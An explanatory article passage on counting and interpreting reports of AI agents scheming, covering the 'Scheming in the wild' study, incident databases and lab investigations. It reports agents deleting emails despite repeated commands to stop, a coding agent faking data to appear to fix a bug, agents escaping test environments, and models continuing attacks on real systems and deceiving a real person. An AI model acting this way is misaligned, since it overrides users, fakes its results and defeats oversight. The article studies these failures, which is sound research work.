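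AISI and OpenAI found early signs of trouble because the agents caused side effects. AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through an anonymity network. At OpenAI, heavy agent traffic caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Agents that caused less disruption might have gone unnoticed for longer.

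Detection bias makes it risky to compare companies by their number of reported incidents. A company that reads every transcript will find more failures than one that reads only a sample, so it could look worse even if their models behave identically.

### Collections of public reports

Other researchers collect incidents that users describe online. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for posts about AI behaving deceptively or against its user's wishes. It considered only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, because these might contain a transcript.

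The search covered five months from October 2025 and found about 3.4 million posts. An AI model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. A post could score 5 or more only if the evidence was clear and scheming was a more plausible explanation than the alternatives. After removing duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, a coding agent invented data to make it look as if it had fixed a bug.

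Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but that is a share of posts, not of AI use. A failure rate would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. The researchers say their method can't provide that number, so the opportunity problem arises here too, this time with the denominator missing altogether.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. About three-quarters of the 698 incidents have the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Users can fake screenshots or mistake an ordinary error for deception. The count also includes behaviour related to scheming that doesn't meet the full definition, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

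Many users never report what they see, and some can't because their work is confidential, so the researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. Some failures are also hard for users to notice. The researchers found no clear cases of a model's written reasoning misrepresenting how it reached its answer, and suggest that such cases may be too subtle to spot outside an experiment.

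The AI Incident Database and a similar OECD monitor have a different bias because they draw heavily on the press, which favours stories that are new, emotional or involve serious harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The difference between 44 and 698 mostly reflects where each group looked and what it counted as an incident.

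### Why the count rose

The number of incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Chance is very unlikely to explain it. But a count of reported incidents is a product of three quantities:

reported incidents = opportunities × failure rate × share of failures that people report

If the use of AI agents tripled over the period and users became 1.6 times as likely to post about a failure, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the failure rate. If use had grown tenfold instead, the same rise would mean the failure rate had fallen by more than two-thirds.

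The researchers tried to allow for growing attention to the subject. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so growing attention probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither number measures how much people used agents or how much work they gave those agents. Several widely used agent products and models came out during the period, including the open-source agent software OpenClaw. People who switched from a chatbot to an agent gave the AI many more chances to delete a file or ignore a command.

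New products may also have changed the evidence that users could share. An agent that deletes a folder leaves a log that fits in a screenshot, while a misleading answer in a long chat is harder to document. More reports would then meet the researchers' standard for clear evidence, even if failures were no more common. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and changes in the models' own tendencies as possible causes, and say they can't separate these with their data.

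A company could separate them by sampling its own agent runs each month, and the public reports could help it decide which failures to look for.

### From incidents to tests

The reviews show that these failures occur outside fiction. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued anyway. Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The incidents on X, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues call "real-world proofs of existence", come from everyday use, but the evidence for most of them is much weaker.

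An incident can also reveal a situation that evaluators had not thought to test. Anthropic says its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one. AISI likewise based its simulated supply-chain test on its incident.

Rerunning a transcript can show whether the outcome was typical. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later restarted that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, and Anthropic now says that the original outcome may have been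 lucky.

Investigators can also use incidents to find conditions that make failure more likely. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and check that each exercise has a solution. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Sealed environments and solvable tasks give models fewer opportunities to fail, so incidents could become rarer even if the models' behaviour didn't improve.
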